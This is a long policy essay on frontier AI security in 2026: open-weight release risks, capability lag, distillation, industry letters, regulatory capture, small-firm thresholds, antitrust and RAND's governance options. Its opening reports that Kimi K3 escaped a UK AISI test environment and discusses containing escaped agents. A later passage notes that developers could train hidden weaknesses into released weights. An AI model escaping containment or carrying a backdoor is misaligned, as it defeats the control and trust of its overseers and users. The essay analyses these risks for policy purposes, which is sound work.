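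Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model a month after launch, it can withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it, which attackers have no reason to do.

Agents are also harder to contain when a model's weights are open. In November 2026, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at UK AISI, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. If a closed developer's agents escape, the developer can at least stop them all, whereas each person who runs an open-weight model has to contain its agents themselves.

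### What openness adds to security

An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so a hospital could search its records for signs of a break-in without sending patients' data to an AI company. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the July 2026 attack, according to The Decoder. It did not know at first who was attacking it, so a defence that did not rely on an outside developer had an advantage.

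Nobody can switch off a model that an organisation already holds, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to keep the weights of their fallback model themselves, along with enough hardware to run it. The hardware can be expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so a small water company would still have to rent access from a provider.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model more closely. UK AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, needs the weights. Supporters often compare open weights with open-source software, where many people can read and repair the code. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code. Repairs also spread less reliably, since a software maker can issue a patch for one faulty line, whereas a developer may have to retrain a model and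 then persuade everyone to replace their copy.

A model can be open to inspection and still be insecure. According to *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, independent tests have found Chinese open-weight models much easier to manipulate than American ones. Several also write less secure code for some users than for others. These findings help buyers only if they look at the tests before choosing a model.

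### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already cause with other models and tools. A model that explains a well-known hacking technique adds little, because an attacker can find the same explanation online, but one that carries out the whole attack for someone with no training may add a great deal.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on models with widely available weights. It compared their risks with those of closed models and existing technology, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

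US policy has been inconsistent since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not on published weights. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, and encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan that July. Its June 2026 order on testing frontier models covers models based on how good they are at hacking, whether or not their weights are public. R&D World (2026) judged that cheap open-weight models were below the order's threshold for now. Some federal agencies and states have also blocked or restricted DeepSeek. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the administration reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models more widely.

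K3 is a good case for applying the test because officials examined it before its weights were public. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates.

Suppose a criminal has already broken into the network of a small, poorly defended company and wants a model to carry out the rest of the attack. The best open-weight model for this had been GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI. The relevant comparison for marginal risk is between the first two columns of figures.

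| Test | GLM-5.2, already public | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best two |

K3 would have given the criminal something new, since no open-weight model had completed the simulated attack before. If it succeeds one time in ten, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But that rate comes from only ten test runs, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and actions that would normally set off an alarm had no consequences.

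The criminal could instead try a closed model, which is far more capable. But UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, so a criminal with an ordinary account would get less help than the last column suggests, and might lose the account.

On these figures, K3 added a moderate risk for organisations with weak security and probably little for those with good defences. That was a reason to warn small companies, but a weak reason to block the release. There would have been a good reason to block it if K3 had taken full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, because no public model could do anything similar.

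The test has a weakness when several developers publish models one after another. Once K3 is public, the next model is compared with it. On one measure of writing attack code, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and K3 scored 32 per cent. If later models scored 40 and then 48 per cent, each would again look like a small step, even though the last would have double GLM-5.2's score. Officials could avoid this by also comparing each model with what was public on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

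### How much time does closure buy?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many tests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. On hacking tasks, UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

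These figures give the age of the closed model that a new open-weight model can match. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, and as well as one from November 2025 on long attacks. UK AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adjust its methods to get the most out of them.

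Newer estimates vary with the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of hacking ability and a more recent model, GLM-5.3. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. A regulator worried about hacking should use the hacking figures, since the gap in hacking can be much longer or shorter than the average across many subjects.

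An average lag also does not show when open-weight models will gain the next dangerous ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. But GLM-5.3, whose weights were released in August, matched closed models from the start of the year, before Mythos. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

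A company that keeps its model closed gains time only until another company publishes one as good. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and some have recently become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of models they released.

The Chinese government may also restrict releases. Draft export rules from October 2026 would cover models that meet certain thresholds, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. One threshold is two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Foreigners could still use some Chinese AI services online, but developers might need permission to let them download the largest models. If China adopts the rules, the lag could grow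 even without American restrictions.

At the September pace, Anthropic's backlog of suspected flaws would take years to clear, so even a seven-month delay is short. Keeping a model closed helps the public only to the extent that somebody uses the delay to fix flaws.

### Copying through the front door

Distillation can shorten the lag. A developer opens accounts to use a closed model, asks it a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer's model can pick up some of the closed model's skill at, say, writing code, at much less cost than developing that skill from scratch, though it does not become an exact copy.

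Many developers use the same technique legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes controversial when a company uses it on a large scale against a rival that forbids it. In July 2026 Moonshot was accused of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, TechRadar reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called such copying stealing, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on advanced American chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

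Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own engineers. The dates suggest that Fable 5 contributed only part of K3's ability. Fable 5 was new in June, and the shutdown kept it from foreign customers until about two weeks before K3's launch. That left little time to collect its answers and train on them, although Moonshot could also have learned from older models.

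The size of that share matters for policy. If distillation explains most of the progress of open-weight models, American developers could lengthen the lag by detecting suspicious accounts and sharing what they find. If it explains little, this would achieve little, and access to chips would matter more. The hacking results provide a hint, because K3 was much further behind on them than its general reputation suggested. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason. This could happen if a closed model refuses many requests for attack code, leaving a copier with few good answers to learn from.

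If that is right, refusals and gated access hide the most dangerous skills from competitors who might publish them, in addition to stopping individual misuse.

### Two letters in July 2026

Reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models led to two public appeals within three days.

On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to Kratsios and the Commerce Secretary on behalf of 179 founders and companies, including Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Proton, which sells encrypted email. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the association asked for safeguards that depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, rather than on whether its weights are public. It accepted stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary's companies control or operate, at least in government and critical infrastructure. But it argued that an American company running downloaded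 weights on its own servers is in a different position, because no foreign company sees the data or can change the model.

That distinction makes sense for spying and sudden loss of service, but other dangers remain. A developer could have trained a hidden weakness into the model before publishing it, so a buyer in a sensitive industry would still need to test the model.

The second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July, signed by Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and others. It admits that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

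OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading closed developers, did not sign the letter at first. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were in Washington that same week arguing the opposite about Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

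Anthropic published its own position on 27 July. It said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but it wanted action against large-scale distillation and warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). By the end of July, even Anthropic, the main holdout, opposed a general ban. The companies still disagreed about distillation and about how dangerous the next generation of open-weight models would be.

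Most of the companies in this debate had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "free AI should be great for hardware". Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that models run on. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose customers when a free one is good enough. Their arguments may still be right, but a long list of signatures is weak evidence about security.

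### The case for restriction

Supporters of restricting open-weight models can argue that abilities are improving quickly, that a release is permanent, and that a government that waits for proof of serious harm will get it only after the model has spread. This is the strongest form of the timing argument for early action, and it does not depend on today's models being catastrophic.

Some signs of harm have already appeared. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This does not show how many of those attacks would have failed without DeepSeek.

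Low prices help attackers as well. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on these long attacks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model, so each attempt would not need to be as good.

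The argument is stronger for biology. A software maker can send out a patch in days, and defenders can use a hacking model to find the flaw first. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Giving everyone a model capable in biology would therefore help defenders much less. Tencent publishes model weights, but its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models to become capable of real harm in hacking and "soon" in biology.

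Dean Ball, a policy commentator who said his posts did not represent OpenAI's views, thinks the most capable open-weight models are becoming too dangerous to distribute unless someone makes a major technical breakthrough in safety. His critics accused him of wanting regulation that would protect companies with closed models. Their worry about who would write the rules is fair, but it does not show that he is wrong about the danger.

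A ban would be hard to carry out, however. The government would have to define which models it covered and stop people from copying files that are already on servers abroad. American courts might also treat weights as speech, as some did with encryption code in the 1990s. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats this question as unsettled and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections either way. A ban on using Chinese models that are already public would take them away from law-abiding American defenders while criminals kept their copies.

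### Between a ban and free release

Several proposals would allow open weights but limit the danger. The main question for each is whether it still works after someone has copied the weights.

A developer could delay release, keeping a model closed while defenders use it and publishing the weights later. Copying the published weights doesn't defeat this approach, because all the protection comes before publication. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. In return, they could cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. The schedule would need exceptions for models that fail their tests. A delay achieves little once a foreign rival has published an equally capable model.

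**Duties for hosts.** Most users of a very large model rent access from a cloud company, even when the weights are public. The Little Tech Association notes in its letter that these companies can check who their customers are, keep records and limit how much each one uses. These steps can help catch attackers who have no hardware of their own, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can run its own copy, and other attackers can choose a careless host abroad. A duty to take these steps also becomes less effective as smaller models become more capable. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

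**Safeguards tied to ability.** Under this approach, testers examine each model for dangerous skills, and the developer publishes the weights only if the model lacks them. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because a user can train away a refusal. Developers can try to eliminate a skill by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by weakening the skill afterwards, as Tencent and Moonshot say they have done for hacking. Testers should then try to restore the skill with further training, since an attacker would do the same. This approach is easier to imagine for biology, where a model can be useful without most knowledge of dangerous viruses. In hacking, finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the user plans to repair it or exploit it.

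Testing before release deserves the most effort because it happens at the last point when anyone can still decide whether to release the model. As with security inspections, the developer could pay for the tests, but it should not choose the tester or set the passing score. A government could set the score and have a body such as CAISI or UK AISI check the results. Both completed a useful assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its launch and before the planned release of its weights, though neither had the power to delay that release.

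## What does the arrangement cost in competition and innovation?

Security duties can protect the largest AI developers from competition. A small firm pays proportionately more to meet them, has less say in writing them and knows fewer of the officials who apply them. Exempting small firms removes much of this problem, but a small firm may also build a dangerous model. Strict security also slows research, though nobody has published a good measure of how much. A theft or an accident may delay a developer more than the precautions would.

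### A fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

Many security costs hardly depend on a company's size. A developer needs people to watch its networks at night whether it has a thousand customers or a million, and a foreign intelligence service won't use weaker methods just because its target is small.

Suppose a law requires every developer to run a security programme costing $20 million a year, and two firms each earn a 15 per cent profit before paying for it. These numbers are invented.

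| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Profit before the programme | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| Programme as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.2% |
| Profit after the programme | A loss of $5 million | $1.48 billion |

The large firm might gain from the law. If two such small rivals closed and their customers moved to the large firm, it would earn an extra $30 million at the same profit margin, more than it spent on the programme.

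Some costs, such as vetting staff, do grow with a company. If the programme cost $5 million plus 0.15 per cent of revenue, the large firm would still pay $20 million. The small one would pay about $5.2 million, a third of its profit, and could probably stay in business.

However, companies that train frontier models are rarely small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that complying with regulation would cost them only a small fraction of what they spend on development. A $20 million programme would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. But Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power. Also, no developer has published what it would cost to reach RAND's highest security levels.

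Mitch and colleagues list barriers to small companies among the risks of strict standards. Of their four ways to govern AI security, they judge that binding federal rules would provide the most security and place the heaviest burden on industry, while self-regulation would do the least of both. These ratings are their own judgements, since no country has yet tried all four.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

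The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies and cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies lobby hard and most customers never notice. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let a new company onto the main routes since 1938.

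Many people make the same charge about AI. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for regulation were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, agreed, though his company would gain if its larger rivals lost influence. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process that generic drugmakers can't afford.

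A company that fears a real danger may ask for the same rule as one that wants to keep out rivals, so its support for regulation proves little. Better evidence of capture would include:

- a rule that costs rivals far more than its sponsor, when a cheaper rule would give as much security;
- a company that supports duties for others but opposes those that would mainly bind itself;
- a fall in the number of new developers where the rule applies, with no similar fall elsewhere;
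- official inspectors who rarely find fault with the firms that helped write the rules, although independent testers do.

Anthropic's proposals give mixed results on these tests. When the company published its framework for regulating advanced AI in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance. But the framework exempts small developers. An earlier Anthropic proposal would have covered companies with revenue of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, and the new one starts at $500 million. The higher threshold makes it unlikely that Anthropic is trying to burden start-ups.

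Other parts look more convenient for Anthropic. It has since given members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws on AI (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a judge. A company that operates in every state would benefit from both provisions. There are also respectable reasons for them, since a single national rule is cheaper to follow and a judge can restrain an official with a political grudge.

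Contact with officials can be as valuable as a favourable rule. A developer that helps the government design a test learns early what the test will measure. The newsletter writer aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning an industry standards body in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Such a body would have useful knowledge, but if only those three companies wrote its standards, other developers would have to follow rules designed around their competitors' systems. Publishing the drafts and giving smaller developers and customers a vote would reduce the three companies' advantage.

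### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Some of the best measurements of how a costly technology rule affects competition come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how organisations of almost any size use personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) compares the suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used, for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Within a week, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated.

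The measure of concentration here is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. Four equal suppliers would score 0.25, while one with 70 per cent of the market and three with 10 per cent each would score 0.52. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase in concentration after the GDPR. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, but they persisted in advertising, the area that regulators were watching most closely.

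Peukert and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Nearly every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively little, so its market share rose.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, and treated any extra decline in the EU as an effect of the law. The first version of their paper, from 2018, estimated that the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 per cent.

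The investment figures are less reliable than the website figures. American companies with European users also had to obey the GDPR, so the United States was not a clean comparison. Peukert and colleagues found that even websites outside the law's reach changed their behaviour. In a 2022 review of research on the GDPR, Johnson named the lack of an unaffected comparison group as a central difficulty. American investment also fluctuated for other reasons in 2018, and a few large deals can move an average. The study covered only a few months after the law took effect, which is too short to show whether investors stayed away or just waited to see how strictly regulators would enforce it.

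These percentages are a poor forecast of the effects of an AI security law. The GDPR applied to millions of organisations and limited the use of data that many of them sold or relied on for advertising. An AI security law could apply to a dozen developers, and it would protect their most valuable property.

Websites seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because they could be held responsible for a supplier's mistakes, and AI customers may do the same. If a law made hospitals and banks responsible for the security of the AI they bought, many would probably choose a famous developer to be safe. Small developers could then lose business even if the law exempted them. An inexpensive independent certificate would help them if the inspections behind it were better than the scans that payment card companies accept.

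### Exempting small firms

Most recent proposals use size thresholds to avoid burdening small firms. One example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the state passed in July 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later retraining. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the American law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the same thresholds.

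Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets a lower computing threshold of 10^25 calculations. A developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research and development. The two approaches can treat the same company very differently, as four invented firms show.

| Firm | Calculations used in training | Illinois | Anthropic's framework |
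|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI research | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue, $100 million of it from AI, and $300 million in AI research | 2 × 10^26 | Heaviest duties | Not covered |
| AI company with $700 million in revenue, all from AI | 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with $20 million in revenue | 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |

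Counting research spending seems wise. A start-up that can raise $2 billion can afford security, and its model may be as attractive to thieves as that of a company with customers. The supermarket chain is harder to judge. It has plenty of money, but its managers may know very little about protecting a frontier model, which is a reason to cover it.

Any sharp threshold can also discourage growth. If the full duties cost $20 million, a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million pays $20 million because it sold $2 million more. Lawmakers can soften this by phasing the duties in over several years or by charging in proportion to revenue. Illinois makes only large developers pay for administering its law.

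Computing thresholds also become outdated. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 calculations today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Many of those 200 will presumably be ordinary by then, so Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time.

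Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today will take about 10^25 in a little over two years. The Illinois law would then no longer cover it, though it would be just as dangerous. A regulator cannot solve both problems by adjusting one number, because the same computing power will produce increasingly capable models.

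### When a small firm builds a dangerous model

A company with 30 employees might use virus data to train a specialised model that would help someone make a biological weapon. The company could be far below every threshold for revenue and computing power. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make sense for this reason.

Illinois deals with part of the problem. For example, smaller developers above its computing threshold must still report serious incidents, but the main section on civil penalties in the engrossed version of the bill names only large developers. The rules would not apply at all to a small specialised model.

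A model's level of protection should depend on what it can do, because that is what attackers care about, whatever the developer's finances. The developer's size matters more in deciding who pays. A public body could offer small firms free tests in the riskiest subjects, such as virology. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the firm would have to protect it properly, and the government could subsidise the work or rent the firm space in a secure data centre.

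A subsidy could reward a company for building something dangerous that it can't afford to protect. The government could avoid this by requiring firms to arrange a test before training a model in a listed subject. A firm that could not secure the finished model would then find out before spending most of its money.

### How security slows research

Basic precautions need not slow researchers much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two lowest levels of protection for research ideas impose little burden, but they expect the top two to change how an organisation works.

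On an isolated network, a researcher can't download new software directly from the internet. Someone has to check it and carry it across. Suppose such checks took 20 minutes of each researcher's eight-hour day. A company with 1,000 researchers would lose the equivalent of about 42 of them working full-time. That loss is noticeable but bearable, and a large developer could hire replacements.

Dividing researchers into separate compartments may do more harm, because people who don't know what their colleagues are doing can repeat a failed experiment or miss a useful idea. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos were doing calculations without knowing their purpose. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. Feynman credited their enthusiasm and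 the better methods they invented once they understood the work, so secrecy can hold back both. This is one man's recollection, however, and his group may have been unusual.

Strict security also makes recruitment harder. Some researchers will refuse background investigations or limits on travel when another developer offers similar pay without them. A rule that applied to all leading developers would remove the other developer's advantage, but universities and foreign companies could still attract people who wanted more freedom.

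Delaying a release reduces the developer's sales and makes users wait for a better model. The 30 days of government access in the June executive order equal about a quarter of closed models' average four-month lead over open-weight models. The developer usually loses less than 30 days, because it can use that time to test the model, prepare the launch and keep working on the next model.

Good public measurements of how these precautions affect research speed are rare. OpenAI has estimated how much computing power its monitoring uses, but that estimate covers only one precaution. Developers could record how long staff wait for approvals and how many experiments they complete before and after a change in precautions. Without such records, a company can exaggerate the burden to avoid a rule, and a regulator can wrongly assume there is none.

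### Accidents and theft are expensive too

Weak security can also stop research. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their training for weeks after the agent incidents of 2026, although no regulator required this. Better test environments would probably have avoided part of the delay, but a careful company might have stopped at some point anyway to study more capable models.

A developer could lose much more of its lead to theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked research ideas could save a competitor years of work. Suppose strict security slows a developer by 5 per cent, or about 18 days of progress a year, while a theft would give a rival a full year's progress. Judged only by its effect on the developer's lead, security would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 5 percentage points. If security slowed research by 20 per cent,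 it would have to reduce the chance by more than 20 points.

The claim that theft would set a developer back more than security measures would is plausible but unproven, because neither the size of the slowdown nor the chance of theft is known. The claim is most convincing for cheap precautions that hardly slow anyone, such as multifactor authentication. For the highest level of protection, whether it holds depends heavily on how likely a determined state attack is. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, which would justify stronger security even where the developer lost time.

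### When rivals work together

Developers could reduce these costs by sharing warnings or paying for tests together, but competition law limits how closely rivals may cooperate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output.

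Firms can share technical details of attacks with fairly little antitrust risk. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as covering information such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it, rather than prices, output or business plans.

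An agreement to slow development is much riskier. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which, if one developer's model fails a safety test, the other developers pause work on similar models. A developer can pause by its own choice without making an agreement, but a binding promise to pause together could be an illegal limit on output, and the inspections and penalties that made the promise credible would help prove it existed. A safety motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

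On September 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies publicly supported him. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming the companies had made an illegal agreement. The subscribers don't object to each company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They would still have to show that the public statements of support amounted to an agreement.

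Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies could discuss safety without one. Most of the competition experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and antitrust agencies were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

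Guidance would be enough for most security work, such as sharing threat information or agreeing on minimum protections. Each company should remain free to do more than the minimum. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts that the European Commission fined several carmakers about $1 billion because they had cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could face similar penalties if they agreed not to exceed a certain level of security.

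Legislation would be a legally safer way to coordinate a pause than a private agreement. Felstead observes that companies that stop work because a statute requires it are obeying the law and have not conspired. So if lawmakers want developers to pause at a dangerous threshold, the government has to set that threshold.

### Would slower American developers help Chinese ones?

David Sacks argued in August 2026 that an AI regulator would create long queues for testing and "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". He compared the regulator to the offices where Americans wait for driving licences (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Mitch and colleagues also accept that strict requirements could give Chinese developers an advantage.

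The argument is reasonable for delays that do nothing to prevent theft. A developer that waits six months for approval of a harmless model could lose its whole lead over foreign competitors. The argument is much weaker for measures that protect weights and research ideas. When China can steal the results, faster American research also speeds up Chinese research at American expense.

China may also restrict its own developers, as its draft export rules suggest, but it is unlikely to copy American limits that aim to keep it behind. Amodei wrote in his essay on slowing development that he wanted to widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper *China Daily* responded that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". An agreement with China to slow down would need terms that both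 countries could accept, but protection against theft needs no agreement, because a developer benefits from guarding its weights whatever its foreign rivals do.

Governments can limit the damage from testing queues by setting a deadline. If the testers have found no specific danger within, say, 30 days, the developer could release its model. The testing body would need enough staff to meet that deadline, or dangerous models would pass because nobody had finished testing them.

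## How can the duties be made binding, and for how long?

A security duty binds a developer only if someone can check the developer's work and penalise failures. By early December 2026, the European Union and California had laws that at least partly provided for this in frontier AI, and New York's was about to take effect. The state laws require a company to publish a security plan and follow it, but let the company decide how strong the plan should be. Congress had passed no similar law, so the federal government still relied mainly on developers' promises.

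### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues rated their four ways of governing AI security on how much protection each would provide, how likely developers would be to comply, and how much it would burden them.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | High | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
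| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

**Mandatory standards** would need a new law. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator that sets the standards, inspects developers and punishes violations. Hackers from the NSA or CISA would test developers' defences. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and those that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to protect it against attacks by states. A company that failed an inspection might get 30 days to repair a critical weakness. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it or halt its training.

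Even this option would not stop a state's top-priority operation, because its standards aim for roughly SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale. The sample fines also have a loophole for start-ups. For the worst violations they start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, but Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at, for instance, 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days of increases, but a start-up with no revenue would pay nothing, however much its investors had given it. Lawmakers could base the cap on research spending where that is higher than revenue.

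Under the second option, the White House budget office would tell agencies to buy AI only from authorised developers. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, would write the requirements. Each developer would choose an accredited assessor to test its systems, and FedRAMP would decide whether to authorise the developer for a set period, such as two years. A developer that neglected its security could lose the authorisation.

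That threat works only on a company that wants the government's business. If federal sales earn a developer $30 million a year and the requirements cost $50 million, it may stop selling to the government. The strictest tier would also require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. No developer has publicly shown that it meets SL5, so agencies would have to wait years or grant exceptions.

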